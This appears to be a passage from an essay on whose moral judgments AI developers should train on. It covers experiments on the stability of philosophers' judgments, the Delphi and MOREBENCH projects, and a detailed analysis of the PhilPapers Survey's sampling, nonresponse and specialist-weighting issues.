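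On other views, right and wrong depend on people's attitudes. In one version, an act is wrong in a society if it breaks the norms that the society's members accept. The developer is then trying to measure people's attitudes themselves, so leaving out cattle farmers would be like leaving out tall people when measuring a country's average height. The remaining measurements could all be accurate, but their average would describe a different population. On this view, ethicists who object to meat are a small group with different norms and are not correcting the public.

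This contrast is useful but oversimplified. Realism gives a developer a reason to look for accurate judges, but showing that philosophers are those judges takes a further argument. If ordinary people are more often right than wrong, Condorcet's result allows a realist to rely on the public just as well. That result also assumes that people judge independently. Philosophers read the same papers and study under the same teachers, so a hundred of them might all make the same mistake. Other people also know some of the relevant facts better. A farmhand, for example, may know more than an ethicist about how a sow behaves in a crate.

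Even if morality depends on attitudes, it doesn't directly follow that everyone's current attitudes should count equally. Many philosophers who hold this view think the relevant attitudes are those people would have if they were well informed and consistent. Philosophers' attitudes could then be evidence of what other people would think after reflection, because philosophers have already done some of the reflecting. But they would mainly show where reflection leads people who chose to study philosophy, and others might start from different attitudes and reach different conclusions.

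People can also be wrong about their own attitudes, as Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann point out in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which reports an experiment on bias in moral philosophers. Even if people's reactions to moral cases reveal only their own commitments, biased reactions would still mislead them about those commitments. So on either view, evidence about how steady experts' judgments are should matter to a developer.

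People's right to a say also doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true. A moral realist can believe that the public is wrong about eating meat and still believe that it has a right to make that mistake.

### How steady philosophers' judgments are

The best-known experiments on this use the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. Many people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man. The traditional justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

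Whether the two acts are morally equivalent should not depend on which a person reads about first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of such cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia, and varied the order. The philosophers had graduate degrees in the subject, and 91 of them had a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics. These are the percentages who gave Switch and Push the same rating on a seven-point scale:

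| Group | Read Switch first | Read Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases changed opinions about Switch but had little effect on opinions about Push. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to judge flipping the switch more harshly, while people who had first approved of flipping the switch did not go on to approve of pushing. Order also affected philosophers about as much as other people in cases of moral luck, such as one drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl, and in cases that compare harming someone with failing to help.

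Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone about the doctrine of the double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the researchers also reordered a pair of moral luck cases to push opinion in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% versus 28%. Among the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that many philosophers reacted to the cases much as anyone else would and then chose a principle that fitted their reactions. Non-philosophers showed no such shift, perhaps because many did not see how the principle related to the cases.

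Rini finds these results puzzling because most of the ethicists must have already encountered and taught trolley cases, and perhaps published on them. Even if philosophers are as prone to bias as everyone else when a case is new to them, these ethicists could have reported the view they already held, and then the order would have made no difference. Rini suggests that the philosophers who shifted may never have formed a settled view. Moral philosophers are supposed to build theories from considered judgments, which John Rawls described in 1951 as confident, stable judgments about cases that are not especially difficult. An unstable reaction to a trolley case is not a considered judgment, so it would do no damage as long as philosophers recognise it as unstable and don't rely on it.

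Rini also infers that most philosophers were unaffected, since even the largest of these gaps was 42 percentage points. That inference is not safe, because a gap between two groups measures only how many more people moved one way than the other. If some moved in the opposite direction, the total who moved was larger than the gap.

In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to find conditions that would shrink the effects. They emailed members of US philosophy departments and other departments that they had not contacted before. Their sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them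 wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

Every participant rated Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. Across both groups, 24% rated Switch and Push equally when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. The order effect was about the same size in philosophers as in other academics, and the instructions to reflect did not reduce it. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, were experts on it or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. The share rating the cases equally rose from 26% to 56% among ethics professors and from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers, although the difference between the increases could be due to chance.

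The experiment also tested framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words. Participants read about an unusual disease that would kill 800 people unless someone acted. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the options were described in terms of people dying, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of people being saved. Among the other academics, the share fell from 83% to 43%. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two wordings would describe different options. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts would know the intended meaning. They add that such a misreading should have affected the second case people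 read as much as the first, but the wording had less effect on the second.

One of the 2012 results did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect at nearly the same rate whether they saw Switch first (59%) or second (62%). The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their reactions to cases.

The second experiment answers part of Rini's objection, since philosophers who reported a stable opinion shifted as much as the others. But professionals may be reluctant to admit in a survey that their views on their own subject are unstable. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that judgments of what people see and hear vary with order too, yet nobody concludes that the senses are useless. How much order effects matter depends on how large and common they are, which two experiments on a few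 kinds of case cannot establish.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Overall, wording influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The clearest effect in philosophers again came from describing outcomes as people dying or being saved. In another scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers showed no significant change. This is the best sign of an advantage for philosophers, but the finding would not hold after correcting for testing several effects at once.

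The same study casts doubt on a result that had seemed to count against philosophers. In 2013, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves than when they imagined someone else doing it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such difference in either group and think the effect probably does not exist.

These experiments weaken one argument for preferring philosophers, which is that training makes their reactions to cases more reliable. They don't give a developer a reason to prefer the public, whose answers were about as unsteady. They also don't count against weak expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier studies in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. Whichever group a developer asks, it would be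 sensible to randomise the order and wording of the cases. Averaging the results would stop one arbitrary order from deciding the outcome, but it would not reveal what an undecided philosopher really thinks.

### A model of the crowd and a test by philosophers

Two projects show what developers can get from each kind of source. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier one, Delphi, a language model that judged everyday actions after training on 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection, it gave the crowd's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Members of the public sent it more than four million queries. General-purpose chatbots have since overtaken Delphi, but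 it remains an unusually clear example of a model trained on a crowd's moral judgments.

The collection combined five existing datasets. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a critique of Delphi's first version, traced much of the material to Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied judgments, and where the datasets recorded their demographics, they were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. Some of the judgments were not moral ones. For instance, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is advice about health.

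The 92.8% figure therefore measures how well Delphi predicted the judgments of a particular group of Americans. Jiang and colleagues said they aimed to describe what people think, not to prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that the answer "it's wrong" is a judgment about what users ought to do, whatever the model's makers intended. A more cautious answer, such as "most of the workers we asked would call this wrong", would have been descriptive, but Delphi's answers did not take that form.

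Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. A moral realist might answer that moral questions can have correct answers that nobody can check. Their example of prejudice against Roma people in Europe is more persuasive, because even if the realist is right, averaging cannot remove an error that most people share. Experts can share such errors too, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery.

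Jiang and colleagues cited Rawls in support of building ethics up from people's opinions, and noted that he later added principles of justice to correct those opinions. But even in his early work, Rawls wanted considered judgments, and a forum for quarrels is an unlikely place to find them. Talat and colleagues complained that the project represented almost exclusively the perspectives of computer scientists and disregarded other fields. Regina Rini, a philosopher who had written the reply to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, co-authored the later version.

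The second project, *MOREBENCH* (2025), tests models against standards written by people with training in moral philosophy. The researchers recruited 53 experts, of whom 34 had a PhD or a law doctorate and the rest had lower degrees and relevant professional experience. Each expert read a dilemma, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness, and wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about it, rather than saying what is right. The expert also weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed the list and could add to it or edit it. This produced 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Another language model checks which criteria a tested model's reasoning meets.

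This design suits weak moral experts, because people who disagree about whether to eat the meal can agree that the friend's feelings are relevant. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but a large one would probably have shown up.

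A high score therefore means that a model raised and weighed the considerations that these experts thought important. The 2025 models in the study were fairly good at avoiding harmful or illegal recommendations, meeting between 72.0% and 85.5% of the criteria for this. They were much worse at explaining how competing considerations fit together, where even the best model met only 65.1% of the criteria. The researchers also tested models on 150 dilemmas that required reasoning within a named moral theory. Models did best with Kant's ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics and David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain.

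The benchmark cannot show that its experts' priorities are the right ones, or that other people share them. Of the 53 experts, 39 were men, and 47 came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A second reviewer from the same pool might not notice what the whole pool had missed. Choosing the weights also goes beyond weak expertise, because deciding that one consideration matters three times as much as another is itself a moral judgment. For example, a model loses points under the criteria on harm for recommending anything illegal. If an activist asked whether to film secretly inside a pig farm where the law forbids it, a model that reasoned carefully and advised going ahead could lose points, although some moral philosophers would defend its conclusion.

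## Who answers a survey of experts

A developer who wants philosophers' views on eating meat can use the PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. They ran it partly because philosophers can be wrong about what their colleagues think, as they explained in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). The figure of 48.0% for the view that eating meat is permissible comes from the 2020 survey and describes only the 1,764 people who answered that question. Anyone who treats it as the view of the profession assumes that the philosophers who ignored the invitation, and those who never got one, have similar views.

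### Who received an invitation

For the first survey, Bourget and Chalmers wrote to philosophers at 99 departments, mostly leading ones in English-speaking countries, and 931 took part. For the 2020 survey, they used PhilPeople, a database of philosophers around the world, and filled its gaps from departmental websites. This gave them a sampling frame of 7,685 people, but the criteria for inclusion varied by country.

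In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, philosophers qualified if they held a permanent or tenure-track post in a department that had at least four members and offered a bachelor's degree. In these countries, 6,112 people qualified. Elsewhere, philosophers qualified only if they had published in English and worked in a department where at least three colleagues had also done so, and 1,573 people met these conditions.

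The list could therefore include a lecturer in Leeds who had never published anything, but not a professor in Seoul with ten books in Korean. Bourget and Chalmers chose this approach because they lacked good information about philosophers who do not publish in English, and because most of their questions came from English-language traditions. Still, six countries supplied four-fifths of the list. A philosopher who writes about vegetarianism only in Hindi, from a tradition that has debated it for centuries, had no chance of inclusion.

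The choice of which philosophers to survey affects some answers more than others. To compare the 2009 and 2020 surveys, Bourget and Chalmers also identified 2,407 philosophers at 100 departments similar to those surveyed in 2009, and 648 of them responded. About 13% of these respondents were theists, compared with 19% of the full sample. The gap was smaller on the question of eating animals and animal products, where the options were omnivorism (both are permissible), vegetarianism (only the products are) and veganism (neither is). *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 46% for omnivorism and 21% for veganism at these departments, and 48% and 18% in the full sample.

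### Who replied

Everyone on the frame got an email, and those who had not responded got reminders after about 10 and 20 days. Most never finished the survey:

| Stage | Philosophers |
|---|---|
| On the sampling frame | 7,685 |
| Initially consented to take part | 2,272 |
| Completed at least 50 questions | 1,785 |
| Went on to answer more than 50 | 1,263 |
| Answered all 100 | 925 |

The 1,785 respondents who completed the survey make up 23% of the sampling frame. They all received the same 40 main questions, including the one about meat, and ten more chosen at random from a list of 60. They could then stop or continue with the other 50, and about half reached the end.

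Men tended to answer more questions than women, and analytic philosophers more than continental philosophers, although both tendencies were weak. Analytic philosophy is the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments and emphasises explicit argument. Continental philosophy covers several traditions that developed mainly in France and Germany. One question, about how to study past philosophers, was optional for some respondents and compulsory for others. Of everyone who saw it, 36.0% favoured reading past philosophers in their historical context, compared with 45.5% of those for whom it was compulsory.

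Bourget and Chalmers call this enthusiast bias, and they could remove it almost completely. The computer assigned the ten extra questions at random, so the people assigned any one of them were a random sample of all respondents. An analyst can ignore the volunteers' answers. The question about meat didn't have this problem because everyone received it.

Respondents could also skip questions or say they were too unfamiliar with the issue. Only 21 people did either on the question about meat, but PhilPapers reports that 370, a fifth of the respondents, did when asked to choose between classical and non-classical logic. The percentages for technical questions therefore describe the philosophers who felt able to answer, who are probably more specialized than the rest.

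### What the questions left out

Bourget and Chalmers kept the 30 questions from 2009 and added 70. A discussion document (PhilPapers 2020) describes many rounds of suggestions and feedback from the site's editors and from philosophers on blogs and social media. A new question had to suit a multiple-choice format and be familiar to at least half of the target population. No question from a non-Western or non-analytic tradition met both requirements.

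The list of people surveyed and the choice of questions reinforced each other. Most philosophers on the list trained in English-speaking departments, so a question about Confucian ethics was unlikely to be familiar to half of them. Once such questions were dropped, philosophers who care about them had less reason to finish the survey. An essay in the magazine The Point argues that leaving out marginalised traditions because few people know them amounts to leaving them out because they are marginalised.

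Respondents to the first survey had raised similar complaints. Bourget and Chalmers read comments from about 600 people and sorted the critical ones into four kinds in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*. Some respondents thought polling philosophers was unphilosophical or silly. Others said the survey neglected non-analytic traditions, the answer options were too brief, or particular questions were flawed.

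They accepted the charge of analytic bias and said they had chosen it deliberately, because analytic philosophy was what they knew. They also admitted to allowing themselves one "pet question" each. They defended the brief options by arguing that longer explanations would favour one side and would themselves need explaining. But the brief options leave some labels without an agreed meaning. "Empiricism" and "rationalism", for example, name two broad camps, so the percentages show which camp people identify with, not which claims they accept.

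The question about meat is clearer because it is about an act. But respondents had to decide what counts as "ordinary circumstances", so people who object only to factory farming could answer either way, as they could on Schwitzgebel and Rust's scale.

The essayist in The Point also raises a more basic objection, which better survey questions would not answer. The essayist argues that much of the best philosophy consists of challenging a question, and that a survey gives the impression that philosophers spend their time choosing between set answers. In "Eating Meat and Eating People", for example, Cora Diamond is plainly troubled by the eating of animals, but she mainly argues that the familiar arguments against it rest on a misunderstanding of what is at stake.

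Diamond could have chosen "other", as 9.9% of respondents did on meat, or written in her own view, so the objection is weaker against the survey as a count of opinions. It matters more for a developer who wants a model to learn from philosophers, because a model trained on the percentages would learn how many philosophers object to eating meat but not why Diamond finds the usual objections inadequate.

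### What reweighting can correct

Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Bourget and Chalmers could not ask nonrespondents what they thought, but they had each person's workplace and publications from PhilPeople. They took a person's specialism to be the area in which that person had published most, and they used software to guess gender from first names, with a third category for names it could not classify.

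They then divided each group's share of the respondents by its share of the target population. A result above 1 means that the group responded more than average. Multiplying it by the overall response rate of 23% gives a rough response rate for the group:

| Group | Ratio | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics and epistemology | 1.54 | 36% |
| Science, logic and mathematics | 0.93 | 22% |
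| Value theory, which includes ethics | 0.89 | 21% |
| History of philosophy | 0.73 | 17% |
| Particular traditions, such as Asian or continental philosophy | 0.51 | 12% |
| Men | 1.12 | 26% |
| Women | 0.77 | 18% |
| Philosophers in Oceania | 1.38 | 32% |
| Philosophers in the United States | 0.97 | 23% |
| Philosophers in Africa | 0.67 | 16% |

Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about three times as likely to respond as specialists in particular traditions. This fits the complaints about the questions, around half of which were about metaphysics and epistemology in a broad sense.

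Reweighting means giving some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches known traits of the target population. Suppose a profession has 700 men and 300 women, and half of the men but only 35% of the women accept eating meat. The true figure for the profession is then 45.5%. If 26% of the men and 18% of the women respond to a survey, the sample will contain 182 men and 54 women, and the estimate will be about 46.6%. Counting each man who responded as 3.8 people (700 divided by 182) and each woman as 5.6 (300 divided by 54) brings the estimate back to 45.5%.

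Reweighting changes the estimate in this example by about one percentage point, even though men and women differ a good deal in both their views and their response rates. It makes a large difference only when some groups respond at much higher rates than others and also hold very different views.

Bourget and Chalmers reweighted their results for gender and specialism together. They left out region because it was only weakly related to people's views and they had too few respondents to divide three ways. Omnivorism fell from 47.5% to 46.9%, while vegetarianism rose from 26.2% to 26.8% and veganism from 18.2% to 18.5%. These percentages are slightly lower than the published ones because they include people who skipped the question. Theism rose from 18.8% to 19.1%, a much smaller change than the one from looking only at leading departments.

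Few results moved by more than three percentage points, and only two moved by more than five. The share of philosophers who think true contradictions are impossible fell the most, from 54.2% to 44.8%. The other large change was in answers to a technical question about beliefs and desires. On ethics, support for flipping the switch in the trolley problem fell from 61.7% to 58.6%, and acceptance of human genetic engineering fell from 56.3% to 53.1%.

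These small changes show that differences in gender and specialism did not distort most results much. Nonresponse could still have distorted the results through differences that the database did not record.

Age could affect the survey's result on eating meat. Of all the answers in the survey, veganism had the strongest association with being young, with a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Bourget and Chalmers did not correct for age, so the survey overstates how common veganism is if younger philosophers were more likely to respond, and understates it if older ones were.

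### When the view itself affects who responds

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who responded think like the people who did not. For example, it uses the answers of women who responded to represent women who did not. This assumption fails if people's views on a question affect whether they respond.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 philosophers, 600 accept eating meat and 400 object to it. The objectors feel strongly and like to be counted, so 30% of them respond to a survey, compared with 20% of the others. The survey gets 120 responses from each side and shows an even split. If each gender and specialism makes up the same share of both camps, reweighting by gender and specialism doesn't change this result, because objectors are overrepresented to the same degree in every group.

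Even a modest difference of this kind in response rates could affect the real survey. If 55% of the 7,685 philosophers in the sampling frame actually accepted omnivorism, the survey would still have produced its 48% if about 20% of them and about 27% of everyone else had answered the question. That gap is slightly smaller than the one between men's and women's response rates.

Without assumptions about nonrespondents, the survey shows only that between 11% and 88% of the philosophers in the frame accept omnivorism. The lower figure counts just the 847 who chose it, and the higher one adds everyone who did not answer the question. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out depends on a judgment about how philosophers behave rather than on the data.

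There is some direct evidence that people's views affected whether they responded. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers received many emails from nonrespondents who thought a philosophical survey was misguided, and they took this as a sign that the attitude was common in the profession. People who think that philosophical questions do not have set answers are less likely to fill in a survey that offers them, so the survey probably undercounts these people. This would most directly distort the results on philosophical method and progress. It is unknown whether it affects the results about meat.

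Election pollsters can learn from their mistakes because the result eventually shows how people voted, but there is no comparable check on a survey of philosophers' views about meat. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which concerns surveys of the effective altruism movement, lists the lack of such a benchmark among the conditions that make it hard to show that a sample is representative. The others are a high nonresponse rate that varies between groups and a sampling frame that misses part of the population. All of these conditions apply to the PhilPapers Survey to some degree. The survey is still much better evidence than a philosopher's impression of what colleagues think, and a developer can reasonably use it to conclude that the profession is divided about meat, though not to determine whether the larger side has 45% or 55%.

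### Where specialists differ from their colleagues

A developer might give more weight to the people who work on the question than to the whole profession. Bourget and Chalmers matched each question with one or two specialisms and compared the specialists' answers with everyone else's. They left out people who had answered "other", so the percentages are higher than the ones above. Omnivorism, for example, rises from 48.0% of all answers to a majority of about 53%.

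| View | Specialists | Share of specialists | Share of other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | Philosophers of religion | 77.8% | 17.0% |
| Race is social | Philosophers of gender, race and sexuality | 96.2% | 71.5% |
| Aesthetic value is objective | Aestheticians | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | Decision theorists | 22.7% | 46.1% |
| Omnivorism | Applied ethicists | 40.6% | 55.1% |
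| Push the man to save five | Normative ethicists | 24.2% | 29.4% |

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 either way.

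Two in five respondents skipped this problem or said they did not know it well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* notes that only 48 of those who answered were decision theorists, so each of them accounts for about two percentage points of that group's result. If five of the two-boxers in the group had switched, its share of one-boxers would have risen from 23% to about 34%. Bourget and Chalmers also made many comparisons and listed those that reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a few of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, although the one about God certainly is not.

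It can also be unclear who the specialists are. On eating meat, Bourget and Chalmers treated applied ethicists as the specialists, who work on practical questions such as abortion and the treatment of animals. Normative ethicists, who work on general theories of right and wrong, were closer to the overall result, with 48.7% favouring vegetarianism or veganism compared with 44.9% of all respondents.

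Philosophers of mind also have a claim to count as specialists on eating meat, because the case against it depends partly on which animals are conscious. They were more likely than other philosophers to attribute consciousness to fish (78.3% compared with 65.9%). Yet at the leading departments, 48% of them accepted omnivorism and only 12% accepted veganism, while 41% of applied ethicists accepted veganism. A developer who defers to specialists on meat therefore gets a different answer depending on whether the developer treats it as a question about minds or about ethics.

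### How much weight changes the answer

Listening to specialists need not mean ignoring everyone else. A developer could count both groups but give the specialists extra weight. Let s be the percentage of specialists who hold a view and n the percentage of other philosophers who hold it. Let w be the specialists' share of the total weight, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (listen to nobody else). The combined percentage is then:

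p = w·s + (1 − w)·n

For omnivorism, s is 40.6 and n is 55.1. If the specialists get 20% of the weight, p is 0.2 × 40.6 + 0.8 × 55.1, or 52.2%. To find the weight at which a majority appears or disappears, set p to 50 and solve for w:

w = (50 − n) / (s − n)

For omnivorism, this is −5.1 divided by −14.5, or about 0.35, so omnivorism loses its majority once applied ethicists carry about 35% of the weight. It would still be the most common view, because its opponents divide between vegetarianism and veganism, so the change matters only under a rule that requires a majority. For theism, it is 33.0 divided by 60.8, so theism gains a majority at a weight of about 54%. No weight reverses the result in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers are a minority in both groups and extra weight for decision theorists makes that minority smaller.

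Solving the formula in reverse shows how much weight specialists have when everyone counts equally. Of the respondents who chose between theism and atheism, 22.0% chose theism. The formula gives that figure when w is about 8%, so philosophers of religion must be roughly 8% of those who took a side. A developer would have to count each of them about thirteen times to raise their weight to 54%. The same calculation suggests that applied ethicists are about an eighth of those who took a side on meat, and that each would have to count about four times to reach 35%. Few people would accept counting philosophers of religion thirteen times without a very good reason, but counting applied ethicists four times is not an unreasonable degree of deference to experts.

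These thresholds are imprecise. If 45% of applied ethicists accept omnivorism, rather than 40.6%, the threshold rises from 35% to about 50%. Chance or nonresponse among the applied ethicists could easily produce that 4.4-point difference.

### Why specialists differ, and what follows for their weight

If the developer only wants to know what philosophers think, the right weight for specialists is their share of the profession, whatever the reason for their views. The reason matters if the developer wants to use philosophers' views as evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that these views are good evidence, and they point out that their data cannot show whether specialising changes people's views or people specialise because of views they already hold.

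Specialists may judge better because they have the knowledge and time to think that Singer credited to ethicists. If so, w should be well above the specialists' share of the profession, and perhaps close to 1. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* responds similarly to atheists who cite the survey's large atheist majority, arguing that if any group has relevant expertise on God's existence, it is philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists.

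The same essay argues that the majority view in the profession is a poor guide to the truth because selection effects have shaped the whole profession. This reasonably casts doubt on the atheists' argument. But selection could have shaped philosophy of religion just as much, so the same reasoning is grounds for caution about the specialists.

Selection is the obvious explanation in this case, since people who already believe in God have more reason than others to spend a career on arguments about God. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018), the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field, what they believed and whether their beliefs had changed. She was looking for what philosophers call irrelevant influences, which affect a person's belief without bearing on whether it is true. The medieval philosopher al-Ghazālī gave an example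 when he observed that Christian children grew up to be Christians and Muslim children to be Muslims.

De Cruz concluded that such factors definitely influence philosophers of religion and, more tentatively, that this should worry them. Her method was limited because her respondents volunteered through a mailing list and blogs, and she relied on their self-reports. She expected self-reports to understate the influences, since philosophers like to think they are persuaded by arguments. She also cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more favourably than atheists did, while atheists preferred the arguments against.

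If selection explained the whole difference, the specialists' answers would contain no extra information, so the developer should give them no extra weight but still count each specialist once, like everybody else. Theists who go into philosophy of religion are still philosophers, and leaving them out would lower theism in the remaining sample from 22.0% to 17.0% merely because many theists had chosen the same subject.

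A third possibility is that specialising changes people's views without improving them. Specialists read one another's papers, review them and train the next generation, so an assumption that most of them share may go unchallenged for decades. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while most Harvard students rejected it. Both groups had presumably studied the arguments, so it is hard to believe that the arguments alone determined their views.

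*Reasons for Concern* (2019), which reports an international survey of philosophers' political views, explains why this might be a particular problem in philosophy. Philosophers accept many claims that seem plausible but can seldom be tested by experiment, so they depend on colleagues to find their mistakes. Colleagues who share an outlook will tend to miss the same mistakes. De Cruz reports a similar complaint about philosophy of religion, where Christian theism and scientific naturalism get most of the attention and views such as pantheism get hardly any.

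An insular literature makes a group of specialists less informative than its size suggests. In the simple case where m people's errors all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging their judgments is as good as averaging those of m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 specialists are equivalent to about nine independent people. A developer looking for the truth would then give specialists less weight than their numbers suggest, provided that the other philosophers were more independent. They might not be, since they too share teachers and journals. In that case the developer would do better to look outside philosophy than to adjust w.

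The three explanations can all be partly true, and their balance probably varies by subject. Selection explains theism among philosophers of religion well, since many people have a religion before they study philosophy. It is a poor explanation of two-boxing among decision theorists, since hardly anyone has a strong feeling about Newcomb's problem before hearing of it. That leaves better judgment and an insular literature, which are hard to tell apart from outside.

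*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* illustrates the difficulty of deciding which experts to count. Its author thinks decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong" to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and guesses that exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy leads people astray. On this account, aestheticians and specialists in ancient philosophy, who favoured one box, would be closer to the general public. The author admits thinking of this explanation after seeing the results, and notes that it doesn't fit philosophers of gender, race and sexuality, who favoured two boxes. A two-boxer could explain the same results by saying that the people who know most about the problem get it right.

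Selection and specialising both seem to affect applied ethicists' views on eating meat. Some must have entered the field because they already cared about animals, and others must have changed their minds when they had to teach the arguments. A study could separate these effects by asking students about meat before they chose a specialism and again ten years later. If future applied ethicists already objected to meat as students, selection would be the main cause. If they came to object later, specialising probably changed their views, though the study could not show whether it had improved them.

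Without such evidence, developers should have to choose and defend a weight before seeing the results, because they could otherwise pick one that favors their own views. For example, any weight between 35% and 54%, applied equally to all specialists, removes the majority for omnivorism and still leaves theism without one. An atheist developer who disapproves of eating meat would find 45% reasonable, while a religious developer who likes eating meat could find good reasons to object to it.

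## Who writes the published record, and how it differs from what experts say when asked

A developer who trains a model on philosophers' papers inherits the specialists' weight from those papers instead of choosing it. That weight depends on who wrote about the question, whose work the journals accepted, how much each author produced and where copies of the papers ended up. A survey has distortions too, but each philosopher can answer it only once.

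### How a profession becomes a body of text

Most philosophers publish nothing on most questions. Buckwalter (2023) observes in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* that researchers tend to take up topics that matter to them personally. Someone who objects to eating meat therefore has more reason to write about it than someone who sees nothing wrong with it. The PhilPapers figures fit this, since applied ethicists, who are the most likely to write about meat, are less likely than their colleagues to accept eating it.

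Agreement also leaves few traces in print. According to *What do philosophers believe?*, philosophers often use widely accepted views as premises and expect arguments only from people who reject them. A paper on whether diners should tip assumes, without saying so, that it is acceptable for restaurants to serve steak, so a count of arguments about meat would leave it out.

Journals then choose among the papers that authors send them. Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, calls journals prioritisation filters, because nobody could read all the philosophy that appears and readers rely on editors to choose what is worth reading. But publications also determine who gets jobs and grants, so authors write what journals will accept, and journals favour novelty. Basu compares this to news about spiders. Because bites are rare, each one makes a story, and readers would overestimate the danger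 even if every story were accurate.

Basu cites a study of medical and scientific abstracts from 1974 to 2015 in which the use of positive words such as "novel" and "innovative" rose by 880%. Either authors have learned to oversell their work or the standard for calling something novel has fallen. A paper that defends what most readers already think about meat will have trouble looking novel, and by now so will one that repeats the standard vegetarian argument. This filter therefore probably favours unusual arguments more than it favours either side.

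Referees' politics may favour one side more directly. *Reasons for Concern*, the survey of philosophers' political views, drew 794 participants from an international mailing list in 2018. Of these, 74.8% leaned left, 14.2% leaned right and 11% were moderates. Among left-leaning participants, 32% said that when assessing a paper they would at least occasionally hold an apparent right-leaning perspective against it, and 20% of right-leaning participants said the same about a left-leaning perspective.

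The imbalance in numbers matters more than the difference in attitudes. If referees resembled the sample, a right-leaning paper would have a 24% chance of going to a left-leaning referee with this attitude (0.748 × 0.32), compared with a 3% chance of a left-leaning paper going to a right-leaning one (0.142 × 0.20). Anonymous review does not help, because referees can still see the paper's conclusion.

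Some arguments are never submitted for publication. Participants also rated how often they would be reluctant to defend an argument of their own, on a scale where 1 meant never and 3 occasionally. The average was 2.61 for arguments with right-leaning conclusions and 1.94 for those with left-leaning ones. This reluctance hardly varied with participants' own politics, so it may have more to do with what colleagues would think than with what participants believe.

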